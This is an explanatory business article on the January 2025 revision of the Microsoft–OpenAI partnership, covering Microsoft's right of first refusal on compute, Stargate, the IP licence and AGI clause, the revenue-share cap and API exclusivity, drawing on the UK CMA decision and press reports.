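# The January 2025 Revision of the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership

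## The partnership before January 2025 and what was announced

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced new terms for its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft did not meet its needs. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology and remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside software use its models. The two companies also continued to share revenue.

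On the same day, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. GeekWire reported that the new terms cleared the way for it. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the contract. The fullest outside account is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed a fifteen-month inquiry by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA read confidential documents but blacked out many details at the companies' request. Other information comes from the companies' public statements, court exhibits, and press reports that rely heavily on unnamed insiders.

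### What the two companies traded

Training large AI models and running them for users take huge numbers of specialised chips connected in data centres, a resource the industry calls compute. Developers without their own data centres rent compute from cloud providers, which own the buildings and machines. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, competes with services from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

OpenAI earns money from products such as ChatGPT and from its application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers and companies send requests to its models from their software. Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), including the models, in Microsoft products such as the Copilot assistants.

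OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. GeekWire found a July 2019 email in which Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was much of a constraint. The email is an exhibit in *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's side selected the exhibits, so they give a partial record. In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced that it wanted to turn the capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with ordinary shares whose charter also names a public purpose.

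### The agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023

OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, when Sam Altman, now its chief executive, negotiated $50 million of computing over three years on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for far more computing to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought this would cost too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

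Microsoft made its first large investment in OpenAI in July 2019. According to GeekWire, it put in $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence in return. The companies signed a Joint Development and Commercialisation Agreement and a Limited Partnership Agreement. Under the first set of terms, as the CMA describes them, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising the technology the partnership produced. It had also contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a change in OpenAI's structure.

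Microsoft and OpenAI amended both contracts in March 2021, and Microsoft invested more money. The CMA redacted the amount, but GeekWire, working from the exhibits, puts it at up to $2 billion and notes that Microsoft did not disclose the deal until January 2023. That estimate is consistent with the CMA's total of $13 billion for the three rounds, which leaves $2 billion after subtracting the two published amounts.

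The third round, in January 2023, was the largest, at $10 billion. While preparing it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had worried about the balance of the relationship. In an April 2022 email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The January 2025 terms revised the 2023 version of the joint development agreement, which runs for about eight years, to 2030.

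That contract required Microsoft to develop and deliver a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI to buy them. Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider for all other computing, so OpenAI's research, products and API ran on its capacity, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services only on Azure. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP, alongside OpenAI's own rights to use it. The licence excluded some IP, including some relating to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches the human mind. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it name a director of the nonprofit, a right it never used and did not carry over into 2023.

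### Demand outgrows supply

In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its capacity limit, at 6 million daily users, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. By autumn 2024 OpenAI expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on computing that year, and $37.5 billion a year by 2029. Those figures come from internal documents that the New York Times reviewed, and Low (2024) reprinted the newspaper's report in *OpenAI, Microsoft's Frayed Alliance Over Leadership, Dependency Reflects Reality*.

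Microsoft could not build data centres that fast. Hood explained why at an investor event in March 2025 (Microsoft, *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference*, 2025). When demand jumped, the company filled the spare room in its existing data centres with AI chips. This helped for a while, but it used up the spare capacity Microsoft kept for ordinary cloud customers. New sites take years because they need land, construction and power, while chips could be added sooner.

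OpenAI's need for money added to the strain. The company was heading for a $5 billion loss in 2024 and wanted more investment. Nadella had been willing to provide it, but *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported that Microsoft reconsidered after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023. Over the following year, OpenAI asked Microsoft for lower prices and for permission to buy compute elsewhere. According to Data Center Dynamics, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that Microsoft was moving too slowly. The complaint became more persuasive when Musk's AI company, xAI, quickly built a giant cluster in Memphis.

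Microsoft had reasons for caution beyond the limits of construction and power supply. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) describes Hood distrusting the company's internal demand projections in late 2024 and slowing its spending. An exclusive supplier that is unwilling to build everything its customer wants can either hold the customer back or let some of the business go.

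### The Oracle arrangement of June 2024

The partnership first visibly loosened on 11 June 2024, when Oracle (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its cloud. Oracle carefully presented the arrangement as an expansion of Azure, saying that Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI were "partnering to extend the Microsoft Azure AI platform" to Oracle's data centres.

Data Center Dynamics, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Microsoft could still call itself OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider because it would technically rent the servers from Oracle and pass them on to OpenAI. OpenAI would run Azure's software on Oracle's machines, and The Decoder reported that the deal therefore counted towards Azure's revenue. In practice, OpenAI was the customer. Bisnow reported that OpenAI negotiated directly with Oracle, with Microsoft technically a party, over hundreds of megawatts of capacity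 at a site under construction in Abilene, Texas.

The Times report describes the event a little differently. Six people told its reporters that Microsoft had agreed to an exception in the contract, and two put the Oracle deal at roughly $10 billion. The two versions are compatible. If exclusivity meant that all of OpenAI's compute had to come from Microsoft, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to choose another provider, even if it paid through Azure. The arrangement formally preserved exclusivity but weakened it in practice at one site. Its purpose was also limited at first. The Decoder noted after the announcement that OpenAI still trained its most advanced models in Microsoft's cloud.

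By October OpenAI was in talks to rent the whole Abilene complex, which would have just under a gigawatt of capacity by mid-2026 and perhaps two gigawatts later. The Information reported that Altman and Friar had told some employees that OpenAI would take a greater part in lining up data centres and chips, instead of relying solely on Microsoft.

### When the companies settled the new terms

Microsoft and OpenAI had described the new terms to the CMA in some detail three months before the public heard of them. In its footnotes on the terms, the CMA cites a submission by Microsoft of 15 October 2024 and one by OpenAI of 17 October 2024. It cites OpenAI's submission for all the main elements: the new Azure purchases, the right of first refusal, and the permission to build capacity with others. It cites Microsoft's for the last two, including six numbered paragraphs on the right of first refusal.

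The footnotes do not prove that anyone had signed. They may describe a draft or an agreement in principle, and the CMA blacked out the passages that might settle the question. Microsoft also had a motive to mention the change early, since it was arguing to the CMA that it did not control OpenAI. The Times report from the same week is no stronger as evidence. Citing one person who did not know the exact terms, it said the companies had been negotiating "in recent weeks" a change to a future contract that would lower Microsoft's computing prices.

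Microsoft's accounts provide better evidence of the timing. On its earnings call of 29 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) told investors that commercial bookings, the value of newly contracted business, had risen 67% in the quarter to 31 December, far above expectations, because of "Azure commitments from OpenAI". Nadella linked these to the commitment announced the week before and called the booked amount "just the first tranche". So OpenAI had signed for at least part of the purchases by the end of 2024. Microsoft's January statement presents the right of first refusal and the Azure commitment as parts of the same new agreement. The companies therefore probably concluded the whole package in the last quarter of 2024, although the word "tranche" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI signed some purchases first and the change to exclusivity later. By 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement,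 Microsoft was telling the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier "in practice".

Deep News' *What Is Microsoft Thinking as OpenAI Backs Oracle?* (2025), summarising a report by The Information, dates the bargain earlier, to the summer of 2024. It says Hood's team agreed with Friar that Microsoft could either meet OpenAI's needs or let it find another supplier. The account is second-hand, and it dates OpenAI's first Oracle contract to July, a month after Oracle's announcement. It may describe an understanding that the companies wrote into a contract in the autumn.

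The White House event on 21 January therefore determined when the revision was disclosed, not when it was agreed. Hood made the same point in March, saying that Microsoft put out the statement so that, when Stargate came out, people could understand what was not changing. The revision may still have been connected to Stargate, since in October 2024 OpenAI was already considering a huge data centre of that name without Microsoft.

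### The statement, clause by clause

Microsoft's announcement reflects that purpose by starting with the rights that continue and describing the changes in three sentences near the end. The table compares the announcement's clauses with the earlier terms, for which the CMA is the main source.

| Old term | January 2025 term | What Microsoft did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's compute, with an exception for Oracle from June 2024 | Microsoft has a right of first refusal on new capacity | How long Microsoft has to answer, whether it must match a rival's price, and what counts as "new" |
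| OpenAI needs Microsoft's consent to obtain capacity elsewhere | Microsoft approves OpenAI's building of additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models" | How much capacity, and how far "primarily" stretches |
| OpenAI must buy a series of Microsoft supercomputers | OpenAI makes a "new, large Azure commitment" covering all its products as well as training | The sum, the prices and the years it covers |
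| OpenAI's API runs only on Azure | No change; customers can buy access from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service | Whether ChatGPT, which is not an API product, may run on other clouds |
| Microsoft has an exclusive IP licence, with exclusions that include some AGI-related IP | Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for its products | Whether the licence stays exclusive, and what happens to it on AGI |
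| Each company shares certain revenues with the other | No change; the sharing flows both ways | The percentages and any limits on the payments |
| Microsoft is the largest investor, with over $13 billion in by October 2024 and capped returns | Microsoft "remains a major investor" | The size of its stake, and what it would become in a public benefit corporation |
| The joint development agreement runs to 2030 | The IP, revenue and API terms continue through 2030 | Whether the right of first refusal lasts as long |

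The size of OpenAI's January 2025 Azure commitment is the hardest missing detail to work out. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY25 Q2* shows its backlog of contracted commercial business rising from $259 billion to $298 billion over the December quarter. That $39 billion increase does not measure OpenAI's commitment, because the backlog covers every commercial customer, shrinks as Microsoft delivers what it has already sold, and, by Nadella's account, included only a first instalment of OpenAI's purchases. OpenAI gave a public figure only for its next commitment, $250 billion of further Azure services, when it announced the October 2025 agreement. That agreement also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal.

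## How the right of first refusal on new compute worked

Under the January 2025 terms, Microsoft had the first chance to supply any additional compute OpenAI needed. If Microsoft did not supply all of it, OpenAI could buy the rest, which the CMA called the "shortfall", directly from other companies, provided it did not use that compute for the API.

Suppose OpenAI needs 1,000 megawatts of new capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw). It asks Microsoft, which agrees to supply 600. OpenAI may then contract with Oracle, or with a specialist AI cloud company such as CoreWeave, for the remaining 400. It can train models there and probably run ChatGPT too, since the API is the only use of such capacity that the CMA names as forbidden.

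If 300 of the 1,000 megawatts are for the API, the API rule requires those 300 to come from Microsoft. If Microsoft offers only 200 megawatts in total, OpenAI cannot buy the other 100 from Oracle for API use. But it could move some training from Azure to Oracle and use the freed Azure machines for the API, if its Azure contracts allow it.

The CMA blacked out several details that determine how strong the right was. These include a phrase qualifying "new compute capacity" and the sentence beginning "This will involve", which presumably set out the procedure, including Microsoft's deadline for answering. The CMA also mentioned "important limitations" on the change, including one that applied to the right of first refusal in particular contract years, but it removed both the limitation and the years. The right may therefore have been tighter in some years than in others.

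### The permission to build, and Stargate

The CMA described Microsoft's other concession, permission for OpenAI to build additional capacity, as a set of waivers. Under the right of first refusal, OpenAI had to go to Microsoft with each new need for compute, whereas the waivers apparently gave Microsoft's consent in advance. They covered an amount of compute (the figure is also blacked out) that OpenAI had to use primarily for training.

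The two channels could overlap. Under the CMA's description, OpenAI could build capacity "from third-party sources", so building may have included renting a site that another company had built. An outsider who saw OpenAI training models in a new data centre could not tell whether Microsoft had declined to supply the capacity or had agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

The CMA connects one project, Stargate, to the permission. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years and start spending the first $100 billion "immediately". The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman. The announcement listed Microsoft only as a technology partner, alongside Arm, Nvidia,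 Oracle and OpenAI.

Stargate needed Microsoft's permission because it would give OpenAI compute from data centres that Microsoft did not run, which the earlier exclusivity terms ruled out. A right of first refusal alone would have been an awkward solution, because Microsoft could have claimed some of the work for Azure after the other investors had committed their money. The new company would then have had data centres without knowing how much OpenAI would use them.

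Stargate's funding figures were plans, and Elon Musk publicly doubted that the funders had the money. Asked about Musk's doubts on CNBC, Nadella replied, "I'm good for my $80 billion", referring to Microsoft's capital budget for the fiscal year, GeekWire reported. Spread evenly over four years, Stargate's $500 billion would come to $125 billion a year, more than Microsoft was spending on all its customers.

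### Matching a rival's price or going first

Lawyers and economists use "right of first refusal" for arrangements that work differently. *First-Purchase Rights* (Kahan, Leshem and Sundaram, 2012) distinguishes two. Under a right of first refusal in the strict sense, the holder may buy an asset on the terms that a third party has already accepted. Under a right of first offer, the seller must go to the holder first and may not then sell to anyone else on better terms than it offered the holder.

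For compute, the roles reverse because OpenAI is the buyer and Microsoft is one of several possible suppliers. If Microsoft had a right to match other offers, OpenAI would get an offer from Oracle, and Microsoft could then take the contract at Oracle's price. If Microsoft had a right to be offered the work first, OpenAI would go to Oracle only for what Microsoft turned down.

The CMA wrote that OpenAI was free to obtain the "shortfall" from third parties, which suggests that Microsoft had the right to be offered the work first. A shortfall is what remains after someone has supplied the rest, and the CMA did not mention OpenAI bringing third parties' prices back to Microsoft. This is only an inference from one word, and the missing sentence about procedure could contain a step that let Microsoft match those prices.

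It could also describe a mixture. *If you are offered the Right of First Refusal, should you accept?* (Grosskopf and Roth, 2009) gives the example of the television series *Frasier*. In 2001 the network NBC had a month to negotiate with the studio, Paramount. If NBC rejected Paramount's last offer, Paramount could sell to another network at that price or higher. If Paramount wanted to accept less, NBC had ten days to match the lower price.

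A mixed right of this kind can hurt its holder. For example, OpenAI could offer Microsoft a contract at a low price and, if Microsoft refused, offer it to Oracle at the same price. Oracle would have trouble asking for more, since a higher price would reopen Microsoft's right to take the work. This strong position against Oracle would make it easier for OpenAI to press Microsoft to accept the low price. Grosskopf and Roth tested the idea with players dividing 25 tokens, and the right shifted the results in the direction their theory predicted.

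### Whether the right would keep rivals away

The standard objection to matching rights is that they discourage other bidders. To bid for a large data-centre contract, a supplier has to spend money finding power, arranging a supply of chips and designing the site. If Microsoft can match the bid, the supplier may spend that money and still lose the contract.

Let *p* be the chance that Microsoft matches. The rival bids only if

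(1 − *p*) × margin > cost of bidding

where the margin is its profit from the contract before the cost of bidding. Take a margin of $200 million and a bidding cost of $50 million. At *p* = 0.5 the expected margin is $100 million, so the rival bids. At *p* = 0.8 it is $40 million, and the rival stays away. The turning point is *p* = 0.75.

*Rethinking Rights of First Refusal* (Walker, 1999) argued that this deterrent effect makes the right costly for both parties to the contract. It inferred that partners in a joint venture must want the right because it makes it harder for one of them to leave. That explanation fits Microsoft, since OpenAI was starting to look for other compute providers.

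Rivals have another reason for caution, which is that the right worsens the "winner's curse" when bidders are all estimating the value of the same thing, as *On the Right-of-First-Refusal*, by Bikhchandani, Lippman and Ryan, showed. A rival wins only when the holder has looked at the deal and declined, which may mean the deal is bad. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and knew its business well, so Oracle might reasonably have wondered why Microsoft was passing up the work. In the paper's model, the holder gains at the expense of the other bidders and the party that granted the right.

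*Preferred Suppliers in Auction Markets* (Burguet and Perry, 2008) finds a less unfavorable result for the buyer in the case closest to OpenAI's, where a buyer gives one supplier the right to match the lowest offer from the others. Under certain assumptions about suppliers' costs, the others bid lower than they otherwise would, because they now have to undercut the preferred supplier's actual cost and not just its asking price. The buyer and the preferred supplier jointly gain, and the other suppliers lose. The job can still go to a supplier with higher costs. If a rival could do the work for $80 million but asks for $100 million, a preferred supplier with costs of $90 million will match the offer and take the job.

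Burguet and Perry's model has no bidding cost, so no potential bidder declines to bid. Which result fits OpenAI better depends partly on how much it cost Oracle or CoreWeave to make a serious offer, which was presumably a lot for sites of hundreds of megawatts.

But all this work compares the right with an open market, which OpenAI did not have before the revision. A rival could then win OpenAI's business only with Microsoft's consent, so even a strong matching right would have been an improvement for a company like Oracle.

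A shortage of data centres weakens the deterrent further, because a supplier with no spare capacity cannot use its right to match a rival's offer. If the chance of a match falls to 0.1, the expected margin in the example rises to $180 million and the rival bids readily. If the right was instead to be offered the work first, Microsoft had already declined by the time rivals bid for the shortfall, so they had little reason to fear a match.

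Scarcity could make the right more burdensome in one way. In a tight market, a rival cloud company with free capacity has other customers waiting, and it must turn them away if it holds that capacity while Microsoft decides. Suppose the delay costs another $100 million. The rival's total cost is then $150 million, and it bids only if the chance of being matched is below 0.25. The unpublished deadline for Microsoft's answer could therefore have mattered as much as the right itself.

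### OpenAI's other suppliers in 2025

Rival providers were generally still willing to sell compute to OpenAI. On 10 March 2025, seven weeks after the announcement, CoreWeave (2025) disclosed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, under which OpenAI would also receive $350 million of CoreWeave's shares. Fortune reported a further contract in May. In September, SoftBank (2025) announced five new Stargate sites with OpenAI and Oracle. Two days later, CoreWeave (2025) announced another expansion, which brought the total value of its OpenAI contracts to about $22.4 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, also lists Google among the companies that signed large compute contracts directly with OpenAI that year.

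| Date in 2025 | Supplier | Value | Stated use | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CoreWeave | Up to $11.9 billion over five years | Training models and serving them to users | Unknown, though the mix of uses fits the shortfall better |
| May | CoreWeave | Up to $4 billion, payable through 2029 | Additional cloud capacity | Unknown |
| 23 September | Oracle and SoftBank, at new Stargate sites | Part of a programme of over $400 billion | AI infrastructure for OpenAI | Probably the permission to build |
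| 25 September | CoreWeave | Up to $6.5 billion | Training | Unknown; either would fit |
| Date unknown | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The $400 billion covers three years of investment across the whole Stargate programme, not just Oracle's contract. By then the programme had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, including the original site in Abilene and CoreWeave's projects. In March Altman had listed the CoreWeave contract separately from "our joint venture with Softbank on Stargate". By September Stargate had become a name for much of OpenAI's computing programme, so the label no longer shows which of Microsoft's concessions a contract relied on.

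The Decoder reported that OpenAI moved much of its training to the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, which Oracle was developing with the data-centre builder Crusoe. OpenAI's arrangement with Oracle there dated from the June 2024 exception, so some of the capacity may not have depended on either the right of first refusal or the new permission.

The best-documented case of Microsoft turning down compute in this period involved CoreWeave. Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025), citing unnamed people, reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of capacity and that OpenAI "snapped up the contract". That option was an agreement between Microsoft and CoreWeave, separate from Microsoft's right of first refusal with OpenAI. Microsoft may have had to decline twice, once as CoreWeave's customer and once as OpenAI's supplier, but no published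 account establishes the second refusal.

Accounts of Microsoft's motive differ too. TechRadar reported that Microsoft withdrew over delays, while Semafor's writer thought the company was becoming choosier about when and where it spent. Under either explanation, Microsoft is unlikely to have fought to keep OpenAI's business with CoreWeave.

According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft paused much of its data-centre construction and slowed its commitments to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Microsoft continued work on land but stopped or delayed constructing buildings and ordering cooling and electrical equipment. Hood's explanation in March had been the long wait for land and power, but this does not explain why Microsoft would halt projects it had already begun.

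Nadella later gave a more commercial reason in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which The Decoder reported. He said Microsoft did not want to seek quick gains by selling cheap compute to a few large AI companies, as Oracle was doing, and preferred a platform with many smaller customers and better margins. This account is flattering to Microsoft, since the business went to competitors, and it describes general strategy rather than a decision on any particular OpenAI request. Still, it fits the slowdown. Microsoft seems to have turned down some of OpenAI's additional demand because it could not build fast enough, and some because it did not want the work at the going price.

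Other suppliers were useful to OpenAI even when Microsoft wanted the work. Quartz called the ability to spread computing among suppliers "leverage", since OpenAI could choose among them on price, available power and distance from its customers. How much leverage OpenAI had while the right lasted depends on the undisclosed procedure for using it. If OpenAI had to go to Microsoft first, it could not easily use an offer from Oracle to bargain Microsoft down unless it had obtained that offer beforehand.

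### The end of the right in October 2025

The right of first refusal lasted about nine months from its announcement, until the agreement of 28 October 2025. In that agreement, OpenAI also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, about eleven times the value of all OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave. OpenAI (2025) did not say over what period it would spend the money.

GeekWire read the loss of the right as a concession Microsoft made in return for the certainty of those purchases. OpenAI's statement supports that reading by mentioning both in a single sentence. The statement doesn't show how much the right was worth, though, because the same agreement also settled Microsoft's shareholding, its licence and several other disputes.

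Judging by the preceding months, the exchange made sense for Microsoft. The right had value only when OpenAI wanted compute that Microsoft was willing and able to provide, and Microsoft had been declining much of OpenAI's new business. A purchase commitment would bring in revenue without Microsoft having to compete for each new contract. OpenAI took on a very large bill, but it could now negotiate with other suppliers without waiting for Microsoft's answer. Six days after the agreement, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, GeekWire reported.

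## The rights Microsoft kept: technology, revenue and the API

Separately from its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, Microsoft kept rights in January 2025 that governed who could use OpenAI's technology, who could sell it and how the two companies divided the income. Microsoft said the rights it kept would all continue through 2030, but the companies rewrote them in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

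### What the IP licence covered

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models themselves, which API customers never handle. In October 2025, OpenAI listed the IP to which Microsoft "retains" rights. The list included model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and IP on data-centre hardware and software. These rights let Microsoft run OpenAI's models on its own machines and build them into Copilot. OpenAI also had to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted the details of what it had to disclose.

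The CMA described Microsoft's licence as exclusive "save for identical rights retained by OpenAI". Lawyers often call this a sole licence, since an exclusive licence normally shuts out even the owner of the technology. OpenAI could sell ChatGPT in competition with Copilot, but it could not give Google the same rights to run OpenAI's models and put them in Google's office software.

OpenAI also faced restrictions on using its own technology, some of which required consent. The CMA gives three examples, two of them from the first half of 2023. In the first, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on the API without OpenAI's help. In the second, Apple approached OpenAI about adding ChatGPT features to its devices, and Microsoft seems to have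 accepted a deal. In the third, from the second half of 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue something the CMA redacted. The redactions also hide whether Microsoft blocked the first project, but OpenAI evidently had to consider Microsoft's interests before choosing a partner.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI kept exclusive rights to certain IP relating to AGI, which left a gap in Microsoft's licence. Microsoft could therefore lose technology it had paid for just as that technology became most valuable. This risk depended heavily on who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would "now" verify any declaration of AGI it made, which suggests that no such verification had previously been required. The announcement did not define AGI or explain who would choose the panel.

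The October agreement also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose. If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2028, Microsoft would have lost the exclusivity of its licence, its exclusive hosting of the API, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research methods. But it would have kept its licence to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under the earlier carve-out, it might have lost access to some of those models.

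OpenAI would still have gained a great deal from a declaration of AGI, so the panel was a valuable protection for Microsoft.

The agreement defined research IP as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. The category included models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In 2031, Microsoft could still put OpenAI's latest released model into Copilot and adapt it, but it would have no continuing right to learn how OpenAI had trained it. If OpenAI used a stronger model internally for a year before releasing it, Microsoft would presumably have to wait for the release to use it.

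Other changes in October loosened the licence on both sides:

- Microsoft lost any claim to IP in OpenAI's consumer hardware.
- OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. Each such release would be an exception to Microsoft's exclusivity.
- Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before a declaration of AGI, limits on computing would apply, but OpenAI said these were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

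On 27 April 2026 the companies made the licence non-exclusive. Under the earlier terms, a declaration of AGI would have ended its exclusivity. Their matching announcements kept 2032 as the end date for models and products. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone and presented the licence to 2032 as its replacement. This overstates the change, because the October agreement had already extended the model licence past AGI.

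The clause may also still apply to research IP, which the April announcement did not mention. If the October rule remains in force, the panel could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods before 2030.

### How the revenue share worked

OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. Neither company has published the rates. The best source for OpenAI's rate is The Information, which reported that the original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, quotes a more detailed account by The Verge. According to that account, the 20% applied to revenue from ChatGPT and the API, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of its revenue from the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sold the models to businesses. Microsoft also paid OpenAI an unknown share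 of revenue from its search engine, Bing.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion, according to *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analysis for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $2.6 billion. If Microsoft had sold $2 billion of OpenAI's models through Azure that year, it would owe OpenAI $400 million at the same rate, and the net payment to Microsoft would be about $2.2 billion.

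Documents that Zitron obtained show Microsoft receiving $493.8 million from OpenAI in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. If the 2024 payments were 20% of OpenAI's revenue, that revenue was only $2.5 billion, but press reports had put it at $3.7 billion. Zitron could not reconcile the figures. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* cites a source who said the payments were net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI, which probably explains the gap.

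The reported figures allow a rough check of that explanation. Twenty percent of $3.7 billion is $740 million, about $246 million more than the leaked figure. If that gap was Microsoft's own payment, then Microsoft sold about $1.2 billion of OpenAI's models in 2024, ignoring Bing. The same calculation for the first half of 2025, using reported revenue of $4.3 billion, gives sales of about $2 billion. Growth that fast is possible. But The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* noted that neither company had confirmed the leaked payments, and the estimates of OpenAI's revenue are also second-hand.

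The revenue share was expensive for OpenAI because it was taken from revenue, whether or not OpenAI made a profit. Rolfes puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, meaning 67 cents of each dollar goes on computing. Paying another 20 cents to Microsoft leaves 13 cents for research, staff and everything else.

Microsoft's accounts do not show how much of its income from OpenAI comes from the revenue share. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). This figure combines revenue-sharing payments with other commercial arrangements. Since 20% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is only $2.6 billion, most of the $24.1 billion was probably payment for Azure. Revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter was another $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

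### The cap on OpenAI's payments

Well before the companies agreed to a cap, OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue. It gave investors projections in which Microsoft's share fell by at least half by the end of the decade, although The Information reported that Microsoft had not agreed to this. Another report in The Information put the projected share at roughly 8% by then, and calculated that the reduction would let OpenAI keep over $50 billion more through 2030.

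The companies did not announce any such cut in the October 2025 agreement. The revenue share would continue until the expert panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period. OpenAI did not say how much longer, or whether spreading the payments changed the total.

In April 2026 Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but their total was now capped. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI could no longer end them.

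Neither company announced the size of the cap. The $38 billion figure comes from The Information, which published it on 11 May 2026, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) repeated that report, so the two are a single source.

At 20%, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. It is unclear whether payments from before April 2026 count towards the cap. Reuters described it as a cap on "total revenue-sharing payments", which could mean all payments since the partnership began or only those still to come. Counting earlier payments would make only a modest difference, because OpenAI's gross payments for 2024 and 2025 would be about $3.4 billion at the full rate. That would leave about $34.6 billion to pay, which corresponds to another $173 billion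 of revenue.

OpenAI's future sales matter far more. Rolfes estimates that uncapped payments could have reached $108 billion to $135 billion through 2030, so the cap would save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. Uncapped payments of that size imply revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion, and the $38 billion cap is about 6% to 7% of that. If the forecasts are right, OpenAI got a reduction at least as large as the one it had promised investors, even though Microsoft did not lower the percentage.

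But the estimate uses OpenAI's own projections, and a cap saves nothing until OpenAI reaches it. Rolfes expects that around 2028, but his other figures imply a later date. He gives revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025, a target of roughly $30 billion for 2026 and a projection of roughly $62 billion for 2028. Even if 2027 revenue matched the 2028 projection, OpenAI would take in about $167 billion over the four years and pay Microsoft about $33 billion. The cap would then take effect in 2029, leaving less time for savings.

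A stock-market listing could eventually reveal the contract's exact terms. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had submitted an S-1, the registration document that American companies file before selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It filed confidentially, so the submission did not make the contract public.

### What API exclusivity prevented

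In early 2025, an insurance company that ran all its software on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and wanted an AI model to read claims could buy Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, but it could not buy OpenAI's API there. It could still use OpenAI's models by opening an account with OpenAI or Microsoft and sending each claim over the internet to Azure. That meant adding a supplier, paying a separate bill and letting customers' data leave AWS. The insurer's employees could also subscribe to ChatGPT.

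Microsoft could use this inconvenience to win cloud customers. The CMA thought access to leading models might become a reason for companies to choose one cloud over another, although it had not yet been a strong one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) credited the exclusivity with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom.

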